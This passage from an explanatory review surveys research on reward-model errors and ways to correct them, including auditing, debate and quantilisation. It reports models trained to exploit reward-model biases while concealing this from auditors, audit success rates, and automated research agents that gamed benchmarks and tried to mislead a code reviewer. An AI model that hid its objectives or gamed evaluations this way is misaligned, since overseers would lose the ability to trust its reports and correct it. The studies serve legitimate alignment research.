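A designer who knew what raters believed could try to allow for it, but this doesn't always work. Suppose a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, and the rater considers the two equally likely. If the feedback shows that this log is worth 6 points, the designer learns only that the two outcomes average 6. They could be worth 6 each, or the honest success could be worth −94 and the other 106. In the second case the agent should always suppress errors. In the paper's notation, B is a table of the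 rater's beliefs and G lists the true value of every possible course of events. The feedback depends only on BG, so if BG′ = 0, then

B(G + G′) = BG,

and no amount of feedback can distinguish G from G + G′. Lang and colleagues call the set of such changes that some reward function could produce the ambiguity.

In four simulated cases, Lang and colleagues compared ordinary training with training that took the rater's beliefs into account. Ordinary training failed to find the best policy in all four, and the adjusted version found it in three. In one of those three, the feedback did not determine the answer according to the theory, and they attributed the success to luck. A more encouraging theorem is that when the feedback leaves no ambiguity, a small enough mistake about the rater's beliefs causes at most a proportionate mistake in the inferred values.

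The designer still needs to know the rater's beliefs about every possible course of events, which is unrealistic. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe beliefs in terms of features. In an early experiment they recall, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, but raters watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. A designer who knew that the raters thought the hand had grasped the ball could count their approval as approval of grasping it, not of placing the hand in front of it.

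This too can leave some values undetermined. If raters always believe that grasping and lifting happen together, their feedback reveals only the combined value of the two. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the raters' beliefs across everything they see vary enough to cover every combination of features that can actually occur.

The designer also doesn't have the raters' list of features. Lang and Forré show that a substitute works if it can represent every set of values and feedback that the true belief model allows, and if it leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model. The work is theoretical, and experiments are needed to test whether such representations meet these conditions.

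### Giving suspect judgements less weight

If a designer can identify the judgements that a bias has probably affected, they may not need to know what the rater would otherwise have said. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use a language model to estimate the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced a comparison. They then set

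β = σ(k(θ − D)),

where σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry formula, θ is a threshold and k controls how sharply β falls as D passes it. This β has nothing to do with the KL penalty. It multiplies the difference between the two scores in the Bradley–Terry formula, so a comparison with a low β has less influence on the reward model.

Suppose three raters make a biased choice and one makes a sound one. If β is the same for all four, the biased side starts with three times the influence, whatever the value of β. If β is 0.1 for each biased choice and 0.9 for the sound one, the biased side starts with a combined influence of 0.3 and the sound side with 0.9.

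Horter and colleagues tested this on about 29,000 multiple-choice cases covering 29 biases. They paired the least biased option in each case with the most biased one and labelled the biased option as preferred three times out of four. A Mistral-7B model chose the least biased option 42.4% of the time before any training and about 1.8% of the time after standard training on these labels. When trained with the adjusted weights instead, it chose that option 67.6% of the time, and its TruthfulQA score hardly changed.

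The gains depended on how reliably the judge detected each bias. For the 21 biases it detected more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points compared with ordinary training. For the four it detected less than 55% of the time, accuracy rose by one point at most. The researchers also needed 20 labelled examples of each bias, which they used to find and reverse cases where the judge consistently pointed to the wrong answer.

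Every pair in this test contains one right and one wrong answer, so identifying the biased choice only requires identifying the wrong answer. The experiment therefore shows that a reward model can learn from a judge that is more accurate than the raters, but not that the method can find mistakes the judge can't detect. The biased labels were also artificial. Real raters may make subtler mistakes, and a judge trained on human text may make the same ones.

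Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism, and they limit the method to biases that psychologists have long studied. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a more extreme version of the risk. In their model, a system that tries to maximise an irrational person's reward can do better by taking control of the person's decisions than by respecting them.

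### Which human errors can be corrected

The unidentifiability theorem applies to a designer who has only behaviour and a preference for simple explanations, but real designers have more information. In the example with three explanations, trusted quality labels would reveal the length bias. The designer must still assume that the labels measure what the rater wants, but this modest assumption doesn't require a complete theory of human irrationality.

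An outside standard, such as probability theory, can identify some human errors. In a well-known psychology experiment, people read about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, and most judged her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A designer can use probability theory to generate as many correct labels for such questions as they want.

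Anchoring is harder to remove. People may agree that an irrelevant number shouldn't affect a price, but its influence varies between products and perhaps between individuals. A correction measured on wine may be wrong for chocolate, so the designer can rely on it only for the cases they have measured.

A missing log entry, like the invented sources that raters could not look up, can cause an error that the designer understands but cannot undo. Showing raters the full record for some cases would help. Lang and colleagues mention combining a few of these expensive ratings with many cheap ones.

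For other errors, people don't agree on what the correct choice would be. Shah and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but takes the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives. The two choices conflict, and the mistaken one can't be identified from the data. Asking the person to reflect may not settle it either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational choice between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The true reward and the error are both undefined until someone decides which judgement counts.

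Human error is hardest to correct for in work that raters can't evaluate, such as a long proof or a plan for a city. The designer may have neither an outside standard nor trusted labels, and the raters' errors may depend on features nobody has noticed. Debate and training with weak supervisors are two proposed ways to get useful feedback in this situation.

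## Which kind of error alignment proposals assume

Debate and weak supervision try to get good results from judges who make mistakes. Other proposals search for the mistakes, make the system uncertain about its reward, or limit how hard it optimises. All of them require some knowledge of the error, though some require much less than others. The papers mostly state what they assume, rather than treating every error as known and correctable. It is often less clear how a developer could check those assumptions.

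### Searching for biases

A search can turn an unknown error into a known one. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, automated such a search with language models and tried it on Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model from the length-penalty experiment. They look for attributes, meaning features of an answer that a short phrase can describe, such as "ends with 'Hope this helps!'". To test an attribute A, a language model rewrites answers into pairs that differ in A and as little else as possible. The strength of the reward model's preference is

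R(A) = average of (reward with A − reward without A).

A separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares the same pairs. J(A) is the share of pairs in which it picks the version with the attribute, counting ties as half. The attribute is a bias if the reward model favors it (R(A) > 0) and the judge disfavors it (J(A) < 0.5).

The search starts from sampled answers and their rewards. A language model proposes attributes that seem to go with high rewards, the program keeps those with the best combinations of high R and low J, and another model suggests variations on them. One search began with spelling mistakes because a sampled answer contained a typo. The reward model penalized spelling mistakes (R = −0.40) and repeated words (−0.76), but it rewarded extra spaces between words (+0.91). The search ended with triple spaces (+0.41), which the judge preferred only 3% of the time. A designer listing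 likely biases probably wouldn't have included triple spaces.

The researchers ran the search on 20 topics. Statistical checks and a manual review left 17 candidates from seven topics, and 10 of these held up for both the reward model and the judge on new prompts. One candidate, a quotation attributed to an official without a source, led the researchers to test invented details more broadly. When users asked about events that had never happened, adding invented details raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, but the judge preferred the invented version only 16% of the time.

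The method needs no description of the bias in advance, but it needs a judge that doesn't share the bias. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy use the judge in place of expensive human judgement, and expect the choice of judge not to matter much if it is capable and broadly aligned with human values. That is reasonable for triple spaces, but less so for a long proof with a subtle mistake, which might fool both the judge and the reward model. The search also discourages attributes that would require major changes to an answer, so it is better suited to finding biases about surface features than a preference for a certain flawed line of argument.

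To find out what their search might miss, the researchers planted three artificial biases in favour of openings like "Sure", section headers and lists. The language model could propose the right attribute even when random noise in the rewards was much larger than the bias. But its success depended heavily on how many of the sampled answers had the attribute, and it did best when the attribute was neither very rare nor nearly universal. The researchers conclude that they have probably missed some biases, though no obvious and pervasive ones. If such a search finds nothing, that is therefore good evidence against common biases that the judge can recognise. It is weak evidence against rare ones, which training can make common, and no evidence against errors that the judge shares.

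A bias can be found and still not be correctable, because R(A) estimates its size only on the prompts in the search, and the size may differ elsewhere. Skywork's model had no preference for lists on a broad mixture of prompts but strongly preferred them in how-to guides. Some of the biases may also never matter. For example, a language model may never write in triple spaces often enough for training to reinforce it.

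### Auditing a trained model

Developers can also check a trained model for the effects of a bad reward. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models and to hide that it was doing so, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version of the same model that was harder to expose. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on documents describing 52 reward-model biases, such as rewarding film recommendations and unnecessary decimal places. They then trained it to prefer answers that exploited most of these biases, and finally to resist questions about its objective. The model also exploited biases left out of the second stage. An automated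 interrogator almost never got it to mention reward models, even when the interrogator knew the model's objective. Making the model write the user's next message or complete a text about "the assistant" also failed, though both methods had worked on the original model.

These tests counted only admissions, but the odd behaviour was visible in the model's answers. When asked to explain photosynthesis, the model gave the efficiency of the process both as a percentage and as odds, and ended by recommending documentaries. A careful reader might have noticed the behaviour even if the model hadn't admitted to it. The researchers also found a feature, a pattern in the model's activations, that appeared when the model exploited a bias. But they found it with the prompts they had used to train the behaviour, and they don't know whether it would have helped an auditor who lacked those prompts.

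*AuditBench* measures how often audits succeed. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and each trained not to confess. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questions each model and then makes ten guesses. With ordinary chat, the guesses included the right behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The most useful tool, which generated varied openings for the model to continue as plain text, raised this to 58.0%. Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. On the hardest group of models, the success rate averaged 22.2% across all the tools, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. The investigator sometimes guessed wrong even when it had the evidence. For example, it had summaries that directly described one model becoming more and more enthusiastic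 as a conversation went on, but it mistook this for sycophancy.

At these rates, a clean audit can be weak evidence. Suppose a developer thinks there's a 50% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and an auditor who never raises false alarms finds nothing. If the auditor detects such behaviours 58% of the time, the probability falls to 0.42/(0.42 + 1), or about 30%. If the detection rate is 22.2%, it falls only to 44%. A real developer does not know the detection rate, but Sheshadri and colleagues could calculate theirs because they had planted the behaviours. They warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely in training, and that nobody knows which of their groups most resembles future models.

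### Repairing failures chosen in advance

Once a failure has a name and a test, AI systems can do much of the work of repairing it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. For each one, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, use it to train a small open model for about half an hour, see the model's scores on three to five benchmarks, and try again. The score on each benchmark was

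gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, whereas its ordinary average would be 53%. Methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities did not count.

For all ten failures, the best-scoring method also improved the model on another benchmark the agents had never seen. These methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always reduced the failure in open-ended conversations with Petri, an automated auditor. The variety of benchmarks seems to have mattered, since optimising for just one did not improve the model more generally. The agents also beat the ideas of 28 experienced human researchers on all seven failures the humans worked on. But the humans could not revise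 their ideas after seeing results, and each of the agents' winning scores was the highest of roughly 150 noisy ones. Chen and colleagues point out that selecting the highest score makes the winning scores too high on average, which is another instance of the optimiser's curse.

A benchmark is itself a proxy, and some of the agents tried to game it. A monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping that random variation would give it a better score. In others, the agent made training data that copied a benchmark's format, or it tried to mislead the reviewer that had to approve its code. None of these attempts became a reported method.

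The study therefore shows that repairs can generalise beyond the tests used to develop them, contrary to the simplest argument against correction. Chen and colleagues neither show nor claim that the repairs extend to failures nobody has identified. Their title limits the result to "well-characterized" failures. Their discussion lists unknown and rare failures as a problem, because without a benchmark the agents "have nothing to hill-climb against".

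They suggest some ways to find such failures, such as training a model to forecast the failures of the next generation of AI systems from those of earlier ones, and automatically turning a few examples of a new failure into a full test. Forecasting works only if new failures resemble old ones in some learnable way, and building a test works only if somebody has already noticed the examples.

### Making the agent uncertain about its reward

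Instead of looking for the error, a designer could tell the agent that the reward probably contains one. Stuart Armstrong takes this to its limit in *All I know is Goodhart*, where the agent knows the proxy and nothing about the error except how likely each possible error is. Suppose the distribution is symmetric, so that for every possible error function, the same function with its signs reversed is equally likely. The errors then average zero for every policy, and

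expected true reward = proxy reward − average error = proxy reward.

An agent that maximises expected true reward therefore acts exactly as it would if it trusted the proxy completely, no matter how large its uncertainty is.

Armstrong then adds one more belief, that maximising the proxy does harm. Let d be some default policy and m the policy with the highest proxy reward. If d has the higher true reward, then

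proxy(d) − error(d) > proxy(m) − error(m),

which rearranges to

error(m) − error(d) > proxy(m) − proxy(d).

The right-hand side can't be negative, because no policy has a higher proxy reward than m. So if an error function satisfies the condition, its mirror image fails it. The remaining errors no longer cancel, so the agent should stop taking the proxy at face value. The condition also becomes stricter for more capable agents, because they can raise the proxy reward of m.

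In Armstrong's example, a factory's proxy counts straight pieces of metal, but the owner wants nails. If the error were equal and opposite, the owner's true reward would be twice the number of metal pieces minus the number of nails. Nobody wants that, and the belief that maximising the proxy is harmful rules it out.

How much this helps depends on how the errors of different policies are related. Suppose an agent can choose between the default, a mild policy and two extreme ones, A and B. The default has no error, the mild policy's error is equally likely to be +2 or −2, and each extreme policy's error is equally likely to be +10 or −10. Policy A has the highest proxy reward, so the agent infers from the new belief that A's error is +10.

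| Policy | Proxy reward | Expected true reward before the new belief | After it, if the errors are unrelated | After it, if all errors have the same sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mild | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Extreme A | 6 | 6 | −4 | −4 |
| Extreme B | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.9 | −4.1 |

The agent chooses the mild policy if all the errors have the same sign, but switches from one extreme policy to the other if they are unrelated. A commenter on the post objected that unless the designer knows something about the structure of the error, the agent will find a very different policy that also scores extremely well on the proxy. One could add the belief that every policy with too high a proxy reward does harm, but the commenter suspected that this might only be a complicated way to describe an agent that stops when the result is good enough.

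Another commenter asked how an agent that knows only the proxy could estimate the distribution of the error. The agent would seem to need information about the true reward that the proxy doesn't contain, and a designer who had that information would have to supply it. The same commenter considered a proxy that omits one feature, like the happiness proxy that left out beauty. The best place to stop depends on how scarce the resources are and how much the missing feature matters. Knowing that exactly one feature is missing and that the true reward is a weighted sum doesn't determine either.

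Armstrong writes that the extra belief "dramatically reduces the effect of Goodhart's law". The table supports this only when errors are related in a helpful way. He also says that arriving at a good reward requires other information besides the belief, so he does not present the belief as a way to correct an unknown error.

### Getting the uncertainty from the designer's choices

*Inverse Reward Design*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, offers an answer to the question of where the distribution comes from. The agent treats the proxy as evidence of what the designer wanted in the environments the designer had in mind. It assumes that the designer was more likely to write a proxy if it leads to good behaviour there:

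probability of choosing a proxy ∝ e^(β × true reward that the proxy leads to in training),

where β now stands for how good the designer is at choosing rewards. With Bayes' rule and some starting beliefs, the agent can work back from the proxy to the likely true rewards.

Suppose a designer tests a robot on grass and dirt, and the robot later encounters lava. The proxy gives lava a value of 0 because the designer never thought about it. Since lava made no difference in the tests, the designer's choice of proxy is equally consistent with any true value of lava. The proxy therefore doesn't change the robot's beliefs about that value. This is useful because the robot can identify which part of its reward is unreliable.

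The robot still has to act on this knowledge. If it thinks lava is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10, the average is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward will cross the lava if going round loses 2 points. Armstrong's symmetric distribution made no difference for the same reason. A cautious robot that compares the worst cases will go round, because it would lose 2 points rather than 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combined their method with risk-averse planning. However, such a robot would also avoid a harmless bridge if it had never seen one in training.

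The method can handle an error that the designer has not noticed, which subtracting a known bias cannot do. But the robot must be able to tell lava from dirt. If its description of the world classes both as "brown ground", it can't recognize the lava as new. The formula also includes a model of the designer's mistakes, which assumes that the proxy did fairly well in training. If the designer is consistently biased in choosing the proxy, the robot will mistake the bias for a preference, as in the earlier examples of people whose mistakes look like preferences.

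*If I were a well-intentioned AI... II* (Armstrong, 2020) describes a similar agent, which has learned to go through a maze to a red door. It is then placed in a maze with a blue door and a red window. Its training is consistent with both a reward for reaching doors and a reward for reaching red objects, so the agent visits both, and it would accept some loss to ask which reward was intended. Armstrong lists the conditions under which Goodhart effects should be a minor concern for an agent of this kind. The agent must average over the possible rewards instead of picking the most likely one, put them on a common scale and account for any diminishing returns. The ideal reward must also be among the possibilities, and the agent must not give it an unfairly low probability.

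This last condition matters most. An agent that considers only doors and red objects can handle its uncertainty sensibly, but if the designer cared about the colour of the floor, averaging over doors and red objects won't account for that. Armstrong states the condition openly, and it fails when an unknown error depends on an unlisted feature.

### Stopping early

Limiting optimisation requires less information, because the designer doesn't have to know where the error lies. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) derives a rule for when to stop optimising that requires only an upper bound on how far the proxy can be from the true reward.

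One approach represents each policy as a point in space, with one coordinate for how often it takes each action in each state (counting later steps less). A reward is then a direction, and a policy earns more the further it lies in that direction. The difference between the proxy and the true reward is the angle between their directions. If the angle is zero, both rewards rank all policies identically. The designer has to supply an upper bound θ on this angle.

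Training begins by moving straight in the proxy's direction. Sooner or later it reaches a boundary, since no policy can take an action more than all of the time, and it has to turn and continue along the boundary. Let φ be the angle between its current direction and the proxy's direction. In the worst case the true reward lies on the other side of the proxy, at an angle of φ + θ from the current direction. Further training is certain to increase the true reward only while φ + θ is less than 90°, which is the same as

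cos φ > sin θ.

The designer can measure cos φ, which is the proxy reward that training gains per unit of distance as a fraction of the highest possible rate. The less the designer knows about the proxy, the sooner training must end. It should stop when cos φ drops to 0.17 if θ is 10°, to 0.5 if θ is 30°, and to 0.87 if θ is 60°.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments such as grids and trees. They had constructed both rewards, so they could calculate the angle between them. Ordinary optimisation made the true reward rise and then fall in 19.3% of the experiments. This never happened with early stopping, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of environment. The rule ends training as soon as any reward within the angle θ would start to fall, even though most of them would still be rising.

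According to the paper, if θ is too small, the policy may in the worst case go as wrong as it would have without the rule. The paper suggests estimating θ from the learning method and the amount of data, or from expensive expert judgements of the true reward. A designer can estimate θ well only with evidence that is free of the error. For example, more ratings from people who all favour long answers could make the designer confident in an angle that is too small.

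### Choosing at random among good options

Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, assumes a baseline that is safe on average instead of a limit on the error. The baseline is an existing way of choosing behaviour, such as sampling answers from a model before reward training. A quantiliser takes the fraction q of baseline behaviour with the highest proxy rewards, such as the top 1%, and picks from it at random in proportion to the baseline's probabilities.

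Restricting the choice to this fraction can make a behaviour at most 1/q times as likely as it was before. So for any kind of harm, measured so that it is never negative,

average harm ≤ average harm under the baseline / q.

If the baseline does 0.001 points of harm on average, a quantiliser with q = 1% does at most 0.1 points on average. This limit holds even if the designer doesn't know which behaviours are harmful or why the proxy overrates them.

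This protection is stronger than a KL penalty's when errors are heavy-tailed. In the earlier example, the starting model made an error above 1,000 once in 100 million answers, and a policy could do so once in 100 answers while its KL divergence from the starting model stayed small. A quantiliser with q = 1% could do so at most once in a million answers.

The strength of the guarantee depends on the baseline. Suppose 1% of the baseline's answers cite invented sources, and the reward model scores them above all the others. One in ten selected answers then has an invented source if q = 10%, and all of them do if q = 1%. A designer who knew how common and harmful such answers were could choose q accordingly, but q has no natural value. The baseline also has to cover whole courses of action. If a system quantilises three successive steps separately with q = 10%, a harmful sequence can become up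 to 1,000 times as likely as under the baseline.

Quantilisation therefore assumes very little about the error but a lot about ordinary behaviour. This may be a good choice when people have long experience with that behaviour, but it is a poor one when the task is new or when an error in ordinary behaviour has gone unnoticed because it is rare.

### Strong models with weak supervisors

In weak-to-strong generalisation, a developer trains a capable model on labels from a less capable one and hopes that the student will do better than its teacher. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in 2023 as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. They measured the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved,

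(student's score − supervisor's score) / (score with correct labels − supervisor's score).

Student models regularly outperformed their supervisors. A capable model may already have most of the knowledge a task requires, so even faulty labels can be enough for it to learn what the developer wants.

Whether a student can learn the correct rule from a supervisor's flawed labels depends on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. Suppose 30% of the labels are wrong. If the mistakes are random, a student that learns the correct rule agrees with 70% of the labels, and it can agree with more only by memorising individual mistakes. Now suppose the supervisor labels every answer correctly, except that it approves all wrong answers longer than 500 words. The correct rule still agrees with 70% of the labels, but the rule "approve if correct or longer than 500 words" agrees with all of them. Training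 to match the labels will favour the second rule if the student can represent it, and a more capable student can represent more such rules.

The supervisor's accuracy is the same in both cases, so the developer can't use it to tell which one applies. Burns and colleagues warned that their small supervisors' mistakes might be harder to imitate than human mistakes, because future models will have learned a great deal about how people think. The proposal requires the errors to be harder to learn than the truth, though it doesn't require a description of them.

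In a more recent case of a weaker model helping to train a stronger one, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 devise training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best, with about 2,400 examples, raised the early version's alignment score in a Petri audit to 65%. The released version, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

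In this experiment, the audit supplied the scores, so the weaker model did not have to grade work it couldn't understand. The audit covered the same ten failures as before, and Chen and colleagues rejected any data that made one of them significantly worse. That check would catch bias substitution among the ten failures, but not substitution of a failure outside them. The results are therefore encouraging about using weak models as researchers, but they don't show how well weak models would do as judges.

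### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge, who may know much less than either, picks the winner. Training rewards the winner. Suppose one debater presents a 100-step proof that the judge could never check as a whole. If step 63 is wrong, the other debater can point to it, and the judge has to check only that step.

Debate can correct a mistake that nobody described in advance, because one side has a reason to find and explain it. With ordinary ratings, nothing in the process draws attention to what the rater missed. A judge's occasional random mistakes need not matter much, since a majority vote among several judges would correct most of them.

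A judge's error persists in debate if pointing it out does not change the verdict. For example, a judge might side with the more confident speaker even after the other has explained that confidence is not evidence. Training would then teach both debaters to sound confident. The designer has to assume that an honest debater can usually overcome the judge's errors, but does not have to know what those errors are. Researchers could test this assumption on questions with known answers, but it is much harder to test on the questions for which people would most want to use debate.

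*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) shows how a developer might one day use debate to argue that a system is safe. A safety case breaks a claim about a system into smaller claims and should explain how the developer has addressed defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail. A persistent bias in the judge would be an obvious defeater here, because the argument relies on the judge's verdicts. According to the sketch's conclusion, the argument "is not strong with current techniques", and developers would need much better ones before they could rely on it.

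Automated researchers might help develop those techniques, but this is a different task from repairing the ten failures. Chen and colleagues say that their results do not cover supervising work that people cannot easily evaluate. They cite an argument by Bowkis and colleagues (2026) that automated researchers could be dangerous on such tasks, because people's judgement is flawed and they would miss the researchers' mistakes.
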